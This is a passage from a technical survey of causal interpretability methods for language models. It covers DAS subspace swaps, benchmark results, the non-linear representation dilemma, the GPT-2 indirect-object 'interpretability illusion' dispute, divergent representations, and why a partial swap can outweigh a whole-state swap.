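The RAVEL ranking is from 2024 and covers one model. MIB, published a year later, tests newer models on a wider set of tasks. It includes RAVEL's city questions, limited to continent, country and language. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so a swap with no effect would again score about 50%. The table gives interchange accuracy for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the accuracy at the best layer in parentheses.

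| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Whole state | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

DAS again performed best for every attribute, including on Llama-3.1 8B. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the state's ordinary coordinates. This is surprising because sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful units, but the result covers only variables that the researchers had named in advance.

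Swapping the whole state works well when the attribute doesn't need to be isolated. In multiple-choice questions, it transferred the letter of the correct answer with 99–100% accuracy at the best layer of each of the three models tested. It was less reliable at transferring the position of the correct answer without its letter. The benchmark tests this with donors that have different letters and a different correct position, and the model should answer with the letter that the base question has at the donor's correct position. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 77% across layers on this test, compared with 44% for the whole-state swap.

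Results for the carry hypothesis from the addition example were poor. DAS reached 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2, where all the methods were near chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly, so that a subspace can't capture it.

### Dividing the whole state without a hypothesis

DAS can find only the variables that a researcher thinks to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the entire hidden state into perpendicular subspaces without naming any variables or running any swaps. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on a variable having only one value at a time. The subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob, for example. The states should therefore cluster around a limited set of values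 within the right subspace.

Suppose four two-dimensional states hold the four combinations of two independent variables, each 0 or 1, with one variable along each axis. Along either axis, every state shares its value with another, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the states have the values 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41 along one of them, and two states no longer have an exact match. The average distance to the nearest neighbour rises to about 0.35 along each axis.

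The method trains a rotation to minimize these distances within each block of coordinates. It starts with small blocks and merges two if they still share too much information.

Huang and Hahn ran their main test on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had found which positions and layers hold certain information, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped each subspace in turn and measured how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Averaged over five tests and three ways of scaling the effects, the coefficient was 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for groups of sparse-autoencoder features, 0.32–0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for random directions. The 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, because they used the same tests to choose the best version of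 their method.

An attribute can also be concentrated in one subspace without being isolated there. If one large subspace held everything the model uses, the coefficient would be high for every attribute, even though the method had separated nothing. Two of the three scalings adjust for the size of each subspace, but this only partly prevents the problem.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B came closer to testing isolation. The prompt falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field of the prize. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training, and it normally copied about 60% of the time. One kind of donor prompt used an invented name throughout, so the model had no knowledge of the person to recall. The other used an invented name only in the false statement, which mainly disrupted copying. Swapping in one 256-dimensional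 subspace from the first kind of donor made the model copy every time, while swapping in the same subspace from the second kind left the share of recalled answers unchanged. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying.

These subspaces are better evidence of structure in the model than trained subspaces with the same effects would be, because the search never used the model's output. However, the method assumes that the model represents different variables in orthogonal subspaces, and Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces.

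### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses rotations, so it can find only variables that lie in a flat subspace. Some researchers have found onion-like and curved representations, which would need a more flexible map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition based on MIB, describes substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions in training. More flexible maps may find variables that rotations miss, but they may also produce the desired outputs by themselves.

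Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the second possibility has no limit in principle. They allow any invertible map φ from hidden states to new coordinates. A swap then replaces some of these coordinates and applies the inverse map. According to their theorem, there is a map under which the network matches any chosen algorithm for the task perfectly, provided that:

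- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer
- at every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

The conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for untrained transformers. The third can fail in theory if the final layer is too narrow, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all of their tokens.

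The example of Paris and Tokyo shows the main idea of the proof. Because the two inputs have different states, φ can turn the first state into the pair (Europe, Paris) and the second into (Asia, Tokyo). Swapping the first entry gives (Asia, Paris), which no real input produces. The inverse map must turn this pair into some hidden state, but the ordinary runs don't constrain which one, so we can choose a state from which the network answers "Asia". If we do this for every combination, the map becomes a lookup table of the right answers. A rotation doesn't allow this choice, because the swap can only produce h_base + P(h_donor − h_base).

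Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the hypothesis well in early layers but poorly in the third, as in the original DAS experiment. A flexible non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, and reached over 80% in an untrained network.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the two names. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% in untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more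 closely.

Using only linear maps assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which is itself a hypothesis. If a linear search fails, as it did for the carry, the variable may be absent or may be stored non-linearly. If a non-linear search succeeds, the map may have computed the variable rather than found it in the model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers had already faced the same problem with probes.

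### Generalisation, and the limits of linear maps

One reply is that a lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map had low accuracy. Their main tests also used new sentences, but with names that had appeared in training. An ordinary held-out set may therefore be too easy, and RAVEL's test on new entities is a better example to follow.

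Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of maps should depend on what we want the explanation to do, particularly how well it predicts new cases. They also note that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This makes linear maps a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence that such variables don't exist, since most researchers had searched only with linear maps.

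Linear maps can also fit structure that the network doesn't use. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it failed in small ones, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in accuracy suggests more caution for wide networks.

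*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can mislead in a trained model. For example, a language model might have an extra neuron, g, that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connection to later layers. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". The state (g, n) could be (−2, −1) after "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) after "The woman next to the counter", so both sentences continue with "is". The two states differ by (4, 0), which has a component of (2, 2) along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping that component from the second sentence into the first would therefore raise n from −1 to 1 and change the verb to "are". The subject's gender would then seem to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for that purpose.

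Testing new sentences would not expose this error, because g records gender in all of them. An isolation test might, at least for a rotation. A donor sentence about "men", with the state (−2, 1), has the same gender as the base, so the swap should leave n unchanged, but it raises n from −1 to 0. A general linear map can pass this test despite the error, because it can read gender alone and still write to n, whereas a rotation has to read and write along the same direction.

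The researchers trained linear maps, slightly more flexible than rotations, on pretrained models and found such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Makelov and colleagues had earlier raised a related objection about directions that are inactive on ordinary inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement between a network and a causal model under every matching intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

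## The disputed direction in GPT-2's indirect-object task

The best-known dispute about subspace swaps concerns one direction in one layer of GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train this direction so that swapping it would change which of two people the model names. The swap had part of the intended effect, but they argued that the layer plays almost no role in the task and that the swap itself created the effect. Two months later, several of the researchers behind DAS published a reply that accepted most of the measurements but rejected the conclusion.

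### How GPT-2 picks the right name

In the indirect-object task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, and the task has been a standard test case since. The model was right on about 91% of Makelov and colleagues' test sentences and on 79.7% of the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

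The dispute involves two of the seven groups of heads. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal into the residual stream at the last position. The signal mainly encodes a position, roughly "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second name", rather than the name itself. The "name-mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

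A researcher can look for the signal with two sentences that differ only in the order of the names. When John is the giver, the signal steers attention away from the second name if the sentence begins with "Mary and John", and away from the first if it begins with "John and Mary". Swapping the first sentence's signal into the second should therefore steer attention away from Mary, who is now the second name, and make the model wrongly answer "John". The signal has only two values, so a single direction could plausibly carry it.

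Makelov and colleagues trained one direction at each of two sites. Both sites were at the last position, between the S-inhibition heads and the main name movers. One was the residual stream after layer 8. The other was the 3,072 neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block, just before the block multiplies them by its output matrix. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block.

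### Disconnected and dormant directions

The output matrix W turns the 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. The nullspace of W therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the neuron values along any direction in it affects nothing later in the model. Makelov and colleagues call such directions causally disconnected.

A direction is called dormant if swapping its value between real inputs has almost no effect, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially. Typically, the neurons hardly vary along such a direction on ordinary inputs, although later layers would respond if they did.

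Swapping either kind of direction alone does little, but swapping a mixture of the two can have a large effect. A swap uses its direction v twice, first to measure how the donor differs from the base and then to add that difference to the base. Suppose v is an equal mixture of a disconnected direction v_dis and a dormant direction v_dor, each of length one:

v = (v_dis + v_dor)/√2

The donor and the base differ only along v_dis, so the measured difference comes entirely from there. But the swap adds this difference along both halves of v, including the one that affects the output. The block's output changes by

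½ [v_dis·(h_donor − h_base)] W v_dor

For a mixture at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α. This is largest at 45°, so training should favour roughly equal disconnected and connected parts. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fits this prediction, with a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a connected part of length 0.75.

Their toy network shows the effect with three hidden units. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x). It then computes the output with the weights (0, 2, 1):

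y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, because it is always 0. Unit 3 carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| What the swap replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
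| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the donor state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4). Its component along the diagonal is 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and donor x′, the swap changes the hidden state to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′.

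The diagonal swap therefore always gives the donor's answer, just as swapping unit 3 does. It works only because it moves unit 2 away from 0, which no input to the network can do. Swapping units 1 and 2 together has no effect, because unit 2 then takes the donor's value, which is also 0.

### The results in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues then tested whether the trained direction in the feed-forward block works the same way. They split the direction into its part in the nullspace of W and the remainder, which is connected to the output, and swapped along each part separately.

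The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so they instead split the trained direction there into two parts. One part lies in the 192-dimensional subspace that three main name movers can use in their queries, and the other is the part those name movers cannot use. The table gives the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) and the interchange accuracy, which here is the share of swaps that made the model give the repeated name.

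| What the swap replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part available to the name movers | 127.5% | 63.1% |
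| Its other part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The feed-forward results resemble those of the toy network. Swapping all the neurons slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, but swapping only the trained direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect alone, was removed.

In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of the trained direction that the name movers cannot use made little difference. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction found without any swaps, the one that most affects the name movers' attention to the two names. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

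### Evidence beyond the output

The two trained directions also differed in other measurements. On ordinary sentences, the disconnected part of the feed-forward direction separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did. Along the direction that the name movers use, the block's output barely depended on name order. After the swap it depended on name order strongly and in the opposite sense, so the swap had made the block produce a signal that it does not normally produce. In the residual stream, only the S-inhibition heads had outputs along the trained direction that differed between the two name orders, as expected from the known circuit.

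A single direction may be too small to capture how the block represents position, so Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces. They then split each basis vector into its two parts and swapped the larger subspace spanned by all the parts. This swap sets each part to the donor's own value, as swapping units 1 and 2 together does in the toy network. FLDD fell from 62% to 17% in the feed-forward block and rose from 190% to 200% in the residual stream.

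The most telling test used a feed-forward block with random weights. The researchers left the real block in place so the model kept working, and added only the change that a swap made to the random block's output. DAS found a direction in the random block with an even larger effect than the one in the real block. A random block has learned nothing about names, so the success of such a swap depends mainly on the block's location. The block receives the position signal from the residual stream, and its output goes to the heads that use that signal.

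Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's neurons will usually reflect the signal, since they are computed from the stream. The output matrix has full rank, so some combination of neurons can produce any desired change in the stream. These two facts provide the disconnected and the dormant direction. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. They also recommend checking any result with evidence other than the output.

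### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The argument also applies to model editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a feed-forward block for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Swapping along this direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. Swapping only the direction's connected part, or all of the block's neurons, had almost no effect.

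ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes a fact by adding a matrix abᵀ to the output matrix of a feed-forward block. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that it can only add multiples of the vector a to the output. For neuron values h, the edit adds (b·h)a, whereas a swap along one direction adds [v·(h_donor − h_base)]Wv. The two are equal at the swapped token if

a = [v·(h_donor − h_base)]Wv and b·h_base = 1

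Every swap of this kind therefore has a matching rank-one edit. The edit also applies at all other tokens, but this made a negligible difference in the experiments.

Conversely, the researchers looked for a single-direction intervention that would imitate a given ROME edit. The intervention replaces h with h − (v·h)v, where v can have any length. It closely imitated the edit in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

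An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit still changes the model as intended, but its success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply from the DAS researchers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their central argument is that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. The toy network's hidden states all lie on the line (x, 0, x), and nothing requires the states of a network to be perpendicular to the nullspace of its next layer. Even the direction of unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the signal, has a disconnected part:

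(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0.

How we judge the diagonal also depends on which axes we choose. The next table describes the same toy network along three other perpendicular axes, the first of which is the disputed diagonal.

| Axis | Value for input x | Output weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|
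| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 | x |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | 0 |

In the rotated axes, the diagonal carries the signal, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The direction of unit 3 is a mixture of the second and third axes, so by the original argument, unit 3 would now be the illusion. Rotating the axes changes only which directions appear to be basic units and which appear to be mixtures. It doesn't change how much the states vary along a given direction or how the output responds to it.

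Makelov and colleagues present this rotation themselves and agree that the labels in the toy network are artificial. Wu and colleagues use a slightly different rotation, in which the three contributions are x, −x and x. The network then computes x − x + x, and one could regard either positive term as the copy that matters. They argue that a network can have several correct high-level descriptions, and that finding a second one is a discovery about its representations.

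Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of swapping only the connected part would wrongly reject unit 3, because that part retains just 20% of the effect. This figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the subspace that the part spans, which requires a vector of length one. Rescaling the part to that length raises the effect to 100%, although Wu and colleagues state that it would weaken the effect further. But the corrected test also gives 100% for the diagonal, because the toy network has a single output and so only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Without rescaling, the diagonal retains 40%, which is more than unit 3. The test therefore cannot identify the illusion in the example that introduced it. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the connected subspace has 768 dimensions.

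The reply also disputes the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", since successful applications of DAS in their own work reach around 85%. They therefore think a careful researcher would never have claimed that the feed-forward direction carries name position. They add that FLDD can be high when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, FLDD is about 50%. In the actual experiment, however, the average starting odds were much higher, at about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name. Halving the logit difference there reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the model keeps its answer.

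Their criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the donor's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This makes the experiment a poor test of DAS as its developers recommend using it. The criticism doesn't affect the algebraic link between swaps and edits, which holds for any direction.

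Wu and colleagues also repeated the name-position experiment and got similar results, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% at the feed-forward neurons. A trained direction reached 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the attention block's output and 69% after the whole layer. The attention block therefore adds most of the signal. No single head in that layer was enough, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%.

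### What the two sides disagree about

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Both find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and find that the feed-forward direction rarely changes the answer. They disagree about what makes one description of a network better than another when both predict the same results.

Makelov and colleagues treat attention heads and feed-forward blocks as meaningful units because earlier research found that they do different kinds of work. The toy network's axes can be rotated freely because its three units form a single layer, but a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. The researchers acknowledge that the block might contain two real position signals that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because the same reasoning would imply such a pair in every feed-forward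 block along the route.

Wu and colleagues judge a description by how well it predicts the results of interventions, rather than giving such priority to the model's components. By that standard, a direction can be good even if part of it is disconnected.

Their argument shows that a disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction. But Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case about this direction, because swapping all of the block's neurons did not have the intended effect, and a block with random weights produced the same phenomenon. Neither result depends on the choice of axes inside the block.

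### When a hybrid state leaves the natural range

The dormant pathway is one example of how a swap can create a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this divergence and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the swapped axes avoids this for every pair of states.

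Grant and colleagues measured divergence in language models with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They compared altered states with natural states that had the intended properties, and used the distance between two sets of natural states as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods they tested: adding an average difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS. Altered and natural states also differed on several other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural state.

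Divergence is often harmless. A change in the nullspace of all later computation cannot affect the output. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap that changes only its size is also harmless, even if the new value never occurs together with the rest of the state. However, whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that leaves the output intact may still alter the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to explain.

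Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a state has four coordinates and the next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns a state to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state.

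| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states now count as class A, but the first does only because it activates unit 3, which no natural state does. The output alone would not show this difference.

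As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. For both altered states, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states. Its sum is 0, so the effect disappears. The check is too strict in this example because it also rejects the second altered state, which used only a unit that class A uses. The network does not classify even the average of the two A states as class A.

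An ordinary swap can also activate a hidden pathway. Suppose the output is the sign of h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs. For the base (1, 1, 1, 1) the sum is 1, and for the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) it is −1. Swapping only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and a sum of −1, which is the donor's answer. Yet on natural inputs h₁ and h₂ cancel, so the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. This resembles the pair of cancelling signals that Makelov and colleagues considered, and Grant and colleagues also think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

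An altered state can also behave as expected in the tested context and fail in another. In an extension of the three-unit example with an added context value, the altered state's prediction changes to a third class once that value exceeds 0.75, while natural states require a value of 1. Tests using only lower context values would not reveal the difference.

### Training swaps to produce natural states

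To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS training objective, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural states that already have the combination of variable values the hybrid state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target t. The loss is

½‖h_new − t‖² − ½ cos(h_new, t)

where cos is the cosine similarity. It is lowest if the hybrid state equals the target.

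They applied the loss to a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters. A small weight on the loss lowered the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing interchange accuracy. With larger weights, the two aims are in tension, since the subspace must produce natural-looking states as well as the right answers.

A second experiment used a small network that sorted artificial states into ten classes. The researchers applied a modified loss only to the subspaces that were supposed to carry the variables, and trained with this loss alone, without the usual objective. Compared with ordinary DAS, the distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% compared with 99.7%). These subspaces also worked better on classes with different spacing from those used in training. Across 30 training runs, the distance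 during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

The result suggests that staying close to natural states has a practical benefit, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from artificial data. The method also needs natural examples of every required combination of values, which Grant and colleagues had to generate specially for the language model. Most importantly, the loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to distinguish the two, and that a smaller distance does not guarantee that no hidden pathway is active.

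### Planted pathways as a test

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer if an intervention pushed a later layer far enough. They could switch the pathways off to determine exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

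Distance from natural states was a poor way to detect successes that depend on a planted pathway. The researchers measured each detector by the probability that it gives such a success a higher score than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

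A test further downstream worked better. It restricts each later feed-forward neuron to its range of values in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable for pathways that only combine neuron values in an unusual way, with each value still in its usual range, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

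The experiments also support Makelov and colleagues' warning about optimisation. When DAS trained on the "he" and "she" task in models with the more visible kind of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5% and the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes on this task relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

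Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 Small, at most 0.8% of any standard method's successes depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range, and the figure for DAS on the indirect-object task was 0.3%. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended heavily on such neurons when DAS could not use the main signal directions.

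These figures do not settle the dispute about the feed-forward direction, because all the swaps were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions. The downstream test also detected at most 2.6% of misleading successes when a planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range, so it would probably miss natural pathways of that kind too.

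## When part of a state moves the output more than the whole state

In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping the trained direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than swapping the whole state that contains it, with FLDDs of 140.7% and 123.6%. Such results are common. In *CausalGym* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and Potts scored several ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as a whole-state swap. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues swapped one direction at every position of a layer and moved the logit difference 109.8% of the way to the donor's value. Swapping the whole state at all those positions gives exactly 100%, because nothing from the base run remains to affect the output.

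A whole-state swap copies everything the donor run computed at the site, so it is puzzling that swapping only part of the state can move the output more. One explanation is that training isolates the relevant variable from information that interferes with it. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue instead that the extra effect comes largely from the training objective.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let z be the log odds of the donor's answer against the base's answer, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the hidden state. A small change v in the state then changes z by about w·v. If Δ = h_donor − h_base, a whole-state swap adds Δ to the base state, a subspace swap adds PΔ, and a swap of the complement adds (I − P)Δ. The last two changes add up to Δ, so

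w·PΔ + w·(I − P)Δ = w·Δ

To first order, the effects of swapping a component and swapping its complement add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping the component alone therefore has a larger effect than swapping the whole state exactly when swapping the complement alone would move the output away from the donor's answer. This holds for any division of the state into perpendicular components.

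Suppose the two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along a unit vector d adds (d·Δ)d to the state, so its effect is (w·d)(d·Δ). The effect is largest when d is halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to the first axis. The table also shows the effects when the gradient is (0, 1).

| Gradient | What the swap replaces | Change in the state | Effect |
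|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Component at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | Its complement | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Component at 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Its complement | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and a swap along that axis has an effect of 1. The direction at 22.5° has a larger effect because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Its complement has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate the opposite way, so the model need not contain a mechanism that opposes the donor's answer. With the gradient (0, 1), the first axis is disconnected and the second is dormant, as in the dispute over GPT-2's feed-forward direction.

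For any single pair, the largest effect of one direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is less than 90°, dividing by the whole-state effect gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1 at 0°, 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60°, 3.38 at 80° and 6.24 at 85°. Swapping along w or along Δ gives exactly the whole-state effect, and swapping along any direction strictly between them gives a larger effect.

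In practice, one direction must work for many pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. This effect lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, while the whole-state effect is the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the first example, these are 1.207 and −0.207, which add up to 1. If all pairs share the direction of w, the angle formula still applies, using a weighted average of their state changes. In that case, the maximum effect stays the same as the subspace grows, until the subspace includes the entire state.

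If the pairs do not share a direction, it may be impossible to match the effect of a whole-state swap by swapping only one direction. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Swapping the whole state has an average effect of 1, but swapping any one direction has an average effect of 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved these first-order results and checked them in Lean, a proof-checking language.

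The theorem does not rule out genuine interference. If Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1), swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, but swapping only the first coordinate has an effect of 2. The donor's second coordinate contributes −1, which pushes the output away from the donor's answer. If that coordinate carries an unrelated feature, the larger effect is the better estimate of what the first coordinate contributes. Additivity holds with or without genuine interference, so only experiments can show whether it occurs in a given model.

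### What different objectives reward

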